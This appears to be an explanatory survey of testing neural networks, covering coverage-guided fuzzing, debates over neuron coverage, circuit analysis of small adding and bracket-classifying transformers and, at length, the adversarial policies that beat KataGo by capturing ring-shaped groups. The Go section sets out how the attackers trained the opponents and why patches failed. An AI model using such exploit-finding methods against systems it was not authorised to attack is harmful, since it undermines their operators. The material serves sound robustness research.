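A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a small collection of valid inputs, called the corpus. It picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result. If the changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, for example by taking the other branch of an if-statement, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. It repeats this and reports any input that crashes the program or breaks a stated property.

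*DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), gives the example of a bug that appears only when the input is the 32-bit number 0xdeadbeef. Random testing would take about 4.3 billion tries on average to find it. If the program compares the four bytes of the input one at a time, with a branch for each, an input with the first byte right reaches new code. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input and then only has to find the second byte. If it always changes one random byte of the last input it kept, each stage takes about 1,024 tries on average and the whole search about 4,100. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, coverage doesn't help because there are no intermediate branches.

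Code coverage is almost useless for neural networks. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, point out that a network mostly multiplies matrices and applies simple operations to the results. The branches in its code tend to depend on the size of the matrices, not on the values in the input, so a right answer and a wrong one often come from the same lines of code. Pei and colleagues ran 15 networks on ten random inputs each, and those inputs covered every line of code in all 15.

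### DeepXplore: new neurons and disagreements

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron here is a unit that computes one of the numbers in a layer, and an input activates it if that number exceeds a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of tests is

(neurons that at least one test activates) / (all neurons)

The ten random inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network at a threshold of 0.75, after each layer's outputs were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

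DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise this figure and also make several networks disagree:

1. It takes an input that all the networks assign to the same class c.
2. It picks one network at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. It changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases

   (the other networks' total confidence in c) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (the neuron's output)

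4. It repeats the third step until the chosen network disagrees with the others.

The first two terms make the networks disagree, and the third increases coverage. The disagreement serves as the oracle, as in a comparison between seeds, so nobody has to label the new inputs. Extra rules keep the inputs realistic. In most of the image tests, for example, DeepXplore could only make the whole picture lighter or darker.

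Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. Starting from 2,000 inputs, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network, averaging about one a second on a laptop. The inputs it generated also covered about a third more neurons than the same number of ordinary test inputs or adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail.

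These results do not show that coverage helped find faults, because the search also directly optimizes for disagreements. Pei and colleagues checked this by running DeepXplore on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three experiments, the term raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%.

They still counted this as a benefit because the disagreements were 7–30% more diverse, as measured by the average distance between each new image and the one it started from. Since only the brightness could change, a larger distance may just mean that the image became much lighter or darker.

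The search is also less effective when networks are very similar. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) objects that images with altered pixels, like those from DeepXplore, may never occur in practice. It instead searches among images that a generative network can produce, which look more like real ones. This problem doesn't arise in arithmetic, because any two strings of digits make a valid sum.

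### TensorFuzz: distance from earlier activations

Odena and Goodfellow considered neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. They cite earlier work in which 25 random images of handwritten digits activated nearly all the neurons in a classifier. TensorFuzz therefore looks at many neurons together. It records an activation vector a(x) for each input x, often just the network's final scores or the layer before them. It keeps a changed input if

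the distance from a(x) to the nearest earlier a(c) is greater than L

where c is any input already in the corpus and L is a distance that the tester chooses. The rest follows the ordinary fuzzing loop. TensorFuzz prefers recently added inputs, changes images by adding noise, and changes text by inserting, deleting or replacing one character. A separate check decides whether an input has caused a failure.

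Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors in a digit classifier. They had deliberately given it a badly written loss function (the formula that scores a network's mistakes during training). The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in its dataset caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found an image that did in each of its ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 images each. The distance rule probably suits this fault well, since it favors unusual activations, and extreme values often cause numerical errors.

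The second experiment compared a classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a compressed copy that used 16-bit numbers. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz then changed test images by at most 0.4 per pixel and found a disagreement for 70% of the images it tried. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of changes.

Both results are valid, but they measure different things. By the 3/N formula, the clean test implies that the two versions disagree on at most about 0.03% of ordinary images. The 70% is the share of images with a disagreement somewhere nearby, not the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree.

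The last experiment is the closest to arithmetic, because its inputs were strings of characters. An LSTM continued text in the style of Shakespeare, and the tester tried to make it produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got it to produce six of them and random search got one. Both methods also made it repeat words, so coverage gave no clear advantage on that fault. Each method was run only once, so the difference in forbidden words could be partly luck.

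Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) combined fuzzing with property-based testing in a new version of *TensorFuzz* and found broken loss functions in popular code repositories. *DeepHunter* (2019), another fuzzer, reports finding four times as many defects in a compressed image classifier as TensorFuzz did.

### Whether neuron coverage tracks faults

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that results credited to high coverage came from targeted search. The finer coverage measures divide the possible activations into many small regions. They found adversarial examples spread throughout these regions, so reaching a new region is little evidence of getting closer to a fault. The DeepXplore experiment fits their argument, since its search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

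Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link on a larger scale. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard methods for making adversarial examples. To vary coverage, they added a term that rewards more even activation across a layer. This produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, six classifiers and two for steering a car.

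They then calculated how coverage correlated with the share of altered images that a network got wrong. Of 64 combinations of network, method and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one experiment with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, the network classified 45% of the images altered for higher coverage as 8s.

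The coverage term competes with the search for errors, which may explain some of the negative correlations. As the term's weight increased from zero to 100,000, the average share of wrong answers fell from 65% to 35%. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to maximize neuron coverage, though they do not call it useless.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided and gradient-based search for adversarial examples. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the coverage-guided method was less effective.

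### Attempts at a better measure

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, trace the problem to treating neurons like lines of code. Unlike a line of code that does not run, a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer. Neurons in a layer also tend to vary together, so counting them one by one misses much of what the layer does.

Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread over a set of tests. For a layer with m neurons, it is

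(1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j

where cov(i, j) is the covariance, which measures how strongly two neurons vary together. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with older measures on real test images and on noisy copies of just 100 of them. One older measure divides each neuron's normal range into ten sections and counts how many the test images reach. The table shows, for one classifier of small photographs, how much coverage each set of test images added to what the training data had already reached.

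| Tests | Ten-section coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real images | 8.9% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.0% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.5% | 0.47 |

The older measure ranks the noisy copies far above the real images, while NLC ranks the real images first.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, dispute both the measure and the comparison. Adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The last layer contributed more than 89%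 of the total score. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also question whether noisy copies are always less diverse from the network's point of view. They recommend judging coverage measures by how well the measures respond to tests that reveal real or deliberately inserted faults. In one such check, they made 101 faulty versions of a classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and images altered without changing the original classifier's answers exposed 46. Yuan and colleagues had treated such altered images as the weaker test.

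There is less evidence for language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes the use of neuron coverage on them as largely unexplored. It counts a neuron as activated by an input if any of the neuron's outputs exceeds the threshold. A transformer's neuron produces an output for every token, so longer texts have more chances to activate it. If each token independently has a 1% chance of pushing a neuron over the threshold, a 500-token text has a more than 99% chance of activating it. A tester could therefore raise coverage just by writing longer prompts.

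### What coverage would measure on an adder

These experiments mostly involved image classifiers, so the following application of the measures to an adder is analysis, not a reported result. Suppose the invented six-digit adder has two neurons for each column, one that activates if the column's digits sum to exactly 9 and one that activates if they sum to 10 or more. A hundred random sums have a 99.98% chance of activating all 12 neurons, but only a 0.9% chance of including a carry run of four or more columns. A tester would almost always reach full neuron coverage without seeing a failure.

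A long carry run is a rare combination of common conditions, and neuron coverage counts each condition separately. A measure that compares whole activation vectors could also miss the failure. The adder correctly answers 399999 for 212344 + 187655, but returns 300000 instead of 400000 for 212345 + 187655. The two sums differ only in the units column, which the adder does not use to compute the leading digit. The activations that produce that digit are therefore the same in both cases, although the digit is right only in the first. The fault is a missing computation, so it has no neuron that a test could activate.

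Coverage could still help if the network had neurons for shorter carry runs. Suppose one activates only when a carry has passed through three columns. A fuzzer would keep the first sum that activates it. About one in 60 random changes to a single digit of that sum would make the column where the carry started add up to 9. If the column to its right produces a carry, the run then passes through four columns and the adder fails.

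A tester can instead measure coverage on the intended algorithm. In long addition, each column has one branch, which passes on a carry if the two digits and the incoming carry total 10 or more. Only two sums, 000000 + 000000 and 999999 + 999999, are needed to cover both outcomes in every column. The adder gets both sums right, so ordinary branch coverage is also too weak.

A stronger measure would count paths through several columns. Each column's digits sum to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible paths through a six-digit sum. The adder fails on six of them. For 100-digit numbers there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ paths, far too many to test.

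A more practical choice is to count each combination of the column where a carry starts and the number of columns it passes through. For n-digit numbers, there are

n(n + 1)/2

combinations, or 21 for six digits and 5,050 for 100 digits. The six-digit adder fails on three of the 21, so one constructed sum for each combination would reveal the fault. Random testing would produce the rarest combination, a carry from the units through all five other columns, only about once in 220,000 sums.

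This count has the properties that Kim and colleagues ask for: it never falls when a tester adds tests, does not depend on the order of the tests, and has a known maximum. Neuron coverage with a fixed threshold also has these properties, so having them does not guarantee that a measure tracks faults. The count is useful here because the combinations separate the sums the adder gets right from those it gets wrong.

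A fuzzer could also use these combinations to guide its search, keeping any sum that reaches a new one and so lengthening carry runs step by step. For addition, constructing the sums directly is easier. Guided search would be more useful for procedures where it is easy to record which path an input takes but hard to write an input for a given path.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend combining measures based on a network's structure with measures that do not depend on it. Coverage of the intended algorithm can also miss failures, because a network can fail on only some of the inputs that the algorithm treats alike. Long multiplication needs no special branch for leading zeros, so covering its branches would not have led a tester to the 99 zeros that broke the Neural GPU.

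## Circular groups in Go: a failure found by a trained opponent

Testers can also train a second network to look for failures in the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their trained opponent plays at a beginner's level, yet it won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo by capturing large groups of stones that formed a ring.

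### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player whose stones occupy or surround more of the board wins.

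A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. Players usually make a group alive by enclosing two separate empty points, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A circular group connects back to itself in a loop, usually with enemy stones inside. Like any other group, it is captured when it runs out of liberties, the empty points next to its stones. This can happen if the opponent surrounds it from the outside and the stones inside survive.

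A short program can count a group's liberties exactly. It starts at one stone, visits every connected stone of the same color, and counts each empty neighbor once. It marks the points it has visited, so it works on groups of any shape. Another exact method, Benson's algorithm from 1976, identifies groups that would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. Whether a less secure group survives depends on both players' best moves. Finding the exact answer can take far too much computation, so a Go network has to approximate it.

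KataGo's network estimates the chance of winning from a position and gives a probability for each possible next move. A tree search then tries sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With a single visit, KataGo relies on the network alone and plays like a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is stronger than any human with more than 128 visits. The version they attacked had learned from about 57 million games against itself.

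### How the opponent learned to win

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use its weights or gradients. They trained a much smaller network, starting from random weights, to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. This network learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, rather than assuming the best possible replies as an ordinary search does, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo in particular.

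A random network would lose almost every game against the full program, and although it can learn something useful from lost games, learning to win that way would be hard. Training therefore began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the opponent won more than half of its games (later three-quarters), it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

In the first training run, the opponent learned to get KataGo to pass too early, then passed in reply and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games. But in some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, and the patched KataGo could no longer pass to avoid moving.

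The researchers repeated the training against the patched program, which produced the opponent that captures rings. Training this opponent took about 2,200 GPU-days, 14% of the researchers' lower-bound estimate for KataGo's own training. The table shows this opponent's results.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule added | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
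| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary for general readers, reports that an earlier version of the opponent, trained with about 8% of KataGo's computing time, won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

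In a typical game, the opponent first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The opponent then slowly encloses the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A novice among the researchers beat the same opponent, so the opponent's wins over KataGo come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

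The researchers also tried much simpler attacks: playing random moves, filling the edge of the board, playing in a spiral, and mirroring KataGo's moves. These won almost no games against the patched program, even when it used no search. Playing millions of games against itself had not removed KataGo's weakness, because large rings are very rare in normal play.

The opponent found the winning strategy in stages. About 40% of the way through training, it mostly captured large groups with few liberties, which were often not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Capturing rings became its main strategy around halfway through training. It did not regularly set traps deep enough to beat KataGo with search until near the end.

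More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the opponent's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, an online Go server. The team had not helped build that program, a customized version of KataGo. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough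 for an amateur.

Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The opponent was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than those of the program it was playing. Pelrine beat Leela Zero without computer help, and other people used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

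Comparing these programs with one another would have been a poor way to find the failure, because they had learned in similar ways and could all lose to the same strategy.

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after they had trained the opponent, and the explanations came later. Nobody has yet worked out the network's faulty procedure in full.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed that the network counts the same liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional. Most of its layers combine information from neighboring points, so information about a group passes from stone to stone. If each stone adds any new liberties of its own to the count it receives and passes on the total, the count stops at the end of a chain with two ends, but in a ring it can return to its starting point and go around again, so that four liberties are counted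 as eight. The exact program avoids this by marking the points it has visited.

To test whether the ring mattered, the researchers changed the color of one or two stones or moved one stone by one point. These edits broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged. KataGo's evaluation should have stayed nearly the same, but in many versions it changed greatly. The expectation that it would stay nearly the same is a metamorphic relation, although it takes a Go expert to confirm that an edit makes no difference to the game. The results are strong evidence that the ring causes the error, but they do not show that double counting is the reason.

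Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations before and after these edits. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each with one number per point on the board) changed across the entire board. The same channels differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions. A further edit had no such effect when the ring was already broken. However, the two versions of the network also differed noticeably in earlier layers, so the fault may start before layer 26. The analysis helps locate the fault but does not identify the rule that the network follows.

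In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether convolution caused the failure. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose attention heads can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals. The original opponent still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after more training won 78% at 65,536 visits.

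The transformer also misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11 × 11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. After the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

This shows that the failure does not require convolution, though a transformer could still learn a count that works only for groups without large loops. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet positions where such a count fails. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

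### Repairs that stopped only the old opponents

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its games against itself started from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. By the 3/N formula, zero wins in 400 games puts the opponent's true win rate at 1,600 visits below about 0.75%. This bound covers only games against that opponent, because the opponent generates the test inputs. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, a new version of the opponent won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

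Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defenses. One was the vision transformer, and the other was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest opponent and the opponent then trained further. The table shows how often new opponents won. The last column compares the total computing time used to train the opponent, including the earlier versions it built on, with the time used to train the defended program.

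| Defense | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | Opponent's wins at 65,536 visits | Opponent's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The rates come from different opponents, so they do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. The May version had learned to handle the opponent that beat the December version, and that opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The new opponent needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, less than 1% of the time spent training KataGo.

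Nearly all the successful opponents still used rings, but these differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The network had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule, much as the Neural GPU learned to carry across 20 digits but not 30.

One opponent exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but its win rate dropped sharply above 1,024 visits. After Wu added such positions to the training data, the opponent won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

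The nine rounds gave partial protection. Tseng and colleagues trained two more opponents against the final program, without using the versions in between. These opponents won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The low win rates are weak evidence that the program is safe at 4,096 visits, since the last opponent from the nine rounds won 59% of games at that setting. Progress in such training is also hard to predict. The original opponent improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly began to beat KataGo even when KataGo used large amounts of search.

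Across the nine rounds, training opponents to find new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, and training KataGo to defend against those attacks took 282. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough collection of attacks, and they recommend looking for ways to produce attacks with less compute. ResTNet, a network they mention that combines convolution with attention, handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

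### Could boundary-value testing have found the rings?

A tester working from the rules of Go would probably vary the number of liberties, the number of enclosed empty points and the distance from the edge. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language model in this way with 1,000 pairs of positions. In each pair, a move left an enemy group with exactly one liberty in the first position but not in the second. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it answered that the move left the group with one liberty in both positions.

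Such a test would not necessarily include large rings, because the rules treat all connected groups alike. The exact counting program does check whether it has already visited a point, which matters for loops. But a solid block of four stones triggers this check, since the program can reach the last stone by two routes. A tester who only wanted to cover every branch could stop at that block.

To find the failure, the tester would have to vary the size of the loop, from no loop to a loop around one point to a loop around a large area. Anyone who has written programs that trace connections could reasonably think of this, because loops are a common source of bugs in such programs. The loop would also have to be in danger, with living enemy stones inside and few ways out. If the loop is safe, a network that overrates its safety still gives the right answer.

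With that idea, a tester could build a few dozen positions by hand and run the network on them in minutes, whereas training the opponent took 2,200 GPU-days. If the other side could capture the ring on the next move, the rules would settle the group's fate. In less obvious cases, the tester could break the ring with a harmless edit and compare the network's evaluations of the two positions. The hand-built ring on the 11 × 11 board shows that such a test can work, although the researchers already knew what to look for when they built it.

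Hand-built positions also don't show whether the failure can occur in a real game. Wang and colleagues constructed a board on which Black can always win by following a simple rule, but KataGo lost 40% of the time as Black when playing against itself. The position looks nothing like normal play, and KataGo might never let it arise. The trained opponent had to reach positions with circular groups through legal moves from an empty board, with KataGo choosing half of the moves, so each win showed that the failure can occur in a real game.

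Once the weakness was public, online players found more ring positions by hand, and Wu also added some of these to KataGo's training data. Tseng and colleagues trained more opponents and still found new rings that beat the resulting versions.

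## An adding transformer whose failures were traced to its circuits

Quirke and Barez studied a much smaller network than KataGo's, a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. They explained most of its calculation. A circuit is the group of parts in a network that together carry out one calculation. This network's circuit cannot pass a carry through more than one column whose digits add up to 9, and a copy of the network got about one sum in 80 wrong.

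### How the network computes a digit

The network reads a sum such as 54321+77779= and then writes the six digits of the answer from left to right. Before it writes a digit, it must compute whether the columns to the right produce a carry.

Quirke and Barez describe its work in terms of three facts about a column:

- Base Add is the last digit of the column's sum.
- Make Carry 1 is whether the column sums to 10 or more.
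- Make Sum 9 is whether the column sums to exactly 9.

To compute the thousands digit, the network uses one head for each of three columns. One head finds the thousands column's Base Add, which has ten possible values. Another determines whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to 9 or does neither. The last checks whether the tens column produces a carry. The feed-forward network then combines these results, which gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 cases. It adds 1 to the thousands digit if the hundreds column produces a carry, or if it sums to 9 and the tens column produces a carry.

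At the next step, each head moves one column to the right, and the network computes the hundreds digit in the same way. It keeps no running carry between steps.

The evidence comes from attention patterns and ablation. In ablation, the researchers overwrite the output of one part of the network, for example with its average over many inputs, and measure what gets worse. Ablating the Base Add head raised the average loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Ablating all three heads at one step mostly caused errors in a single answer digit. Quirke and Barez believe the feed-forward network has memorized the 60 cases, but they had not confirmed this by experiment.

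### Adding 77778 and 22222

The correct answer is 100000. The units column sums to 10, and its carry has to pass through four columns that each sum to 9. The table applies the rule for the thousands digit to every column.

| Answer digit | Column sum | Carry the rule adds | Digit by the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
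| Thousands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundred thousands | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hundreds digit is right because the carry starts in the units column, two columns to the right, which is as far back as the rule checks. For the thousands digit, the two columns to the right each sum to 9 and the carry starts one column further away, so the rule omits it. The result is 099000.

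Only the wrong 9 in the thousands place follows directly from the circuit. The two leading digits depend on the part Quirke and Barez did not work out.

### How many sums fail

If the rule applied to every digit, the network would fail whenever a carry passes through two or more columns. A five-digit sum has room for only one such run, so the formula for the expected number of carry runs gives the failure rate directly:

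3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.0135

or 13,500 in a million sums.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the follow-up study, includes a one-layer network that reproduces the original results. It got 12,621 of a million test sums wrong, or 1.26%. If the test sums were uniformly random, the rule predicts this failure rate to within about 7%. The close match implies that the network usually gets the leading digits wrong on the sums covered by the rule, because errors in the thousands digit alone would account for only 0.45% of sums.

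The follow-up describes the one-layer circuit differently, saying that the network adds a carry only if it originates in the neighbouring column. Under that rule, 555 + 446 becomes 0901, while the original rule gives 0001 and the correct answer is 1001. A network that could not pass a carry through even one column that sums to 9 would get about 17% of five-digit sums wrong, so the measured error rate supports the original account.

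Some of the original figures fit the rule less well. The final losses that Quirke and Barez list are highest for the tens digit, which the rule always gets right, and lowest for the units digit and the two leading digits. Each training step used only 64 sums, so losses from the end of training may be mostly noise. Comparing the digits the network writes with those the rule predicts would be a much better test.

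### Whether the circuit or the failure came first

In the introduction to the original paper, Quirke and Barez write that analysis predicted the failure and that experiments then confirmed it, but the rest of the paper describes a less direct process. They first listed the steps any correct adder needs, including passing a carry through columns of 9. They then sorted the training sums by the steps each required and plotted the loss for each group. Loss was low if a carry passed through one column of 9 and high if it passed through more. They then present the circuit as an explanation of this behaviour.

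They had also made sums with long carries more common in the training data, because such sums are so rare. They therefore knew from the rules of addition, not from the network's weights, that these sums needed special attention.

This is much closer to partition testing than to mechanistic prediction, because the intended algorithm supplied the classes and the measured loss showed which class failed. The "analysis" in the introduction may refer to the list of steps, in which case both accounts are correct. Either way, the paper is weak evidence that reading a circuit can find failures that other methods miss, because testing about 240 random sums would have given a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

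The circuit is more useful for working out how far the failure extends. It gives the carry length at which errors begin, the first digit to go wrong and the wrong digit to expect. Quirke and Barez found the same attention pattern in networks that add 15-digit numbers. If those networks follow the same rule throughout, they should get about 6% of random sums wrong.

Quirke and Barez also trained a second network with a different seed, a different training method and a slightly different answer format. It had the same weakness, and they concluded that both networks use essentially the same algorithm, so comparing their answers would probably miss most of these errors.

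### A second layer and harder training data

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 networks on sums and differences of 5 to 15 digits. All but the one-layer copy had two to four layers. The researchers again looked first at which inputs their early networks got wrong. They made those inputs more common in training, then analysed the circuits of the networks that had become accurate.

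They changed 60% of the training data. To create long carries, they picked some columns at random and changed one number's digits so that those columns summed to 9. For subtraction, they added more problems with negative answers. They also added more pairs of identical numbers, because an early network had answered −000000 instead of +000000. Only one in a million random pairs of six-digit numbers is identical, but a boundary-value tester would probably try such a pair early.

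Training on more examples with long carries made a one-layer network learn faster but did not reduce its final loss. Adding attention heads did not reduce it either. The smallest design that helped had two layers with three heads each.

| Networks trained on | Number | Fewer than 10 errors per million on each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

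The seed still mattered for subtraction. Two six-digit networks with the same design and the same amount of training made 2 and 3,889 errors per million.

The accurate adders classify each column in one of three ways: it produces a carry (1), it does not (0), or it sums to 9 and the answer is still undecided (U). To find the carry into a digit, the algorithm reads the columns from left to right and replaces each U with the result of the next column. For 77778 + 22222, the columns are

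U, U, U, U, 1

so the carry into the leading digit is 1. The same method gives a carry into every other column of 9, and the answer comes out as 100000.

### What it means to verify the circuit

The algorithm itself is easy to prove correct. An incoming carry affects whether a column produces a carry only if the column's digits sum to 9. The first column to the right that does not sum to 9 therefore determines whether a carry arrives, and if there is no such column, no carry arrives. The researchers also ran a version of the algorithm on a million sums without an error, but the proof covers sums of every length.

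The researchers tested whether trained networks carry out this algorithm. In all 27 accurate networks that could add, an automated search found parts that seemed to perform each required step, and ablating those parts had the expected effect.

Four networks were examined more closely with activation patching, which copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Copying only the value for the deciding carry changed exactly the answer digit that depended on it, while copying a value with the same carry did not change that digit. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the network uses the value.

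The researchers also checked whether the parts they had found were enough to do the addition. They divided a five-digit adder into 152 pieces, each a head or feed-forward network at one position in the text. They kept the 48 pieces marked as useful on their map and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The adder retained 94% of its original accuracy. It retained none when they kept 48 random pieces instead. With a harsher replacement method, the adder retained 62% with the mapped pieces.

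These results support the explanation but cannot support a claim about rare failures. The explanation loses 6% of the accuracy, which is thousands of times the networks' error rate of one in 100,000. The evidence for the 99.999% figure is therefore the million test questions, not the circuit.

Ablation can also overlook parts that can substitute for each other. In a six-digit network that could add and subtract, the mapped parts retained only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers, and 37% on those with negative answers. The missing parts were attention heads that deliver the borrow. Removing any one of them barely lowered accuracy, so ablation had missed them. Restoring about ten raised the accuracy to at least 94% of the original.

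One detail of the analysis does suggest new inputs to test. A network that performs both addition and subtraction starts to guess the sign of the answer from the first digit of the first number. An 8 or 9 makes a positive answer more likely, but the researchers note that this guess is sometimes wrong, which makes a very low loss harder to reach. A tester could try subtractions such as 812345 − 934567, where the first digit suggests the wrong sign. Errors on these inputs may be very rare, since later steps can correct the guess.

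### Bracket classifiers

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked in a different order when it reverse-engineered a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string such as (()()) is balanced because every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. The network classified 99.99% of random strings correctly, so there was no obvious class of failures to explain.

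One way to check a string is to read it from right to left. It is balanced if it contains equal numbers of both brackets and if no ending of the string has more opening brackets than closing ones. The network does roughly this:

1. A head in the first layer spreads its attention over the brackets from each position to the end of the string. This gives p, the share of them that are opening brackets.
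2. The feed-forward networks check whether p is exactly one half for the whole string and whether it exceeds one half at any position.
3. Two heads in the last layer bring the results to the position where the network gives its answer.

arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a guide to the ARENA course in AI safety research, analyses a classifier of the same design. It describes the two heads in the last layer as sharing the work, with one mostly responsible for unequal counts and the other for endings with too many opening brackets. The evidence is stronger for the part of the circuit that compares the total counts.

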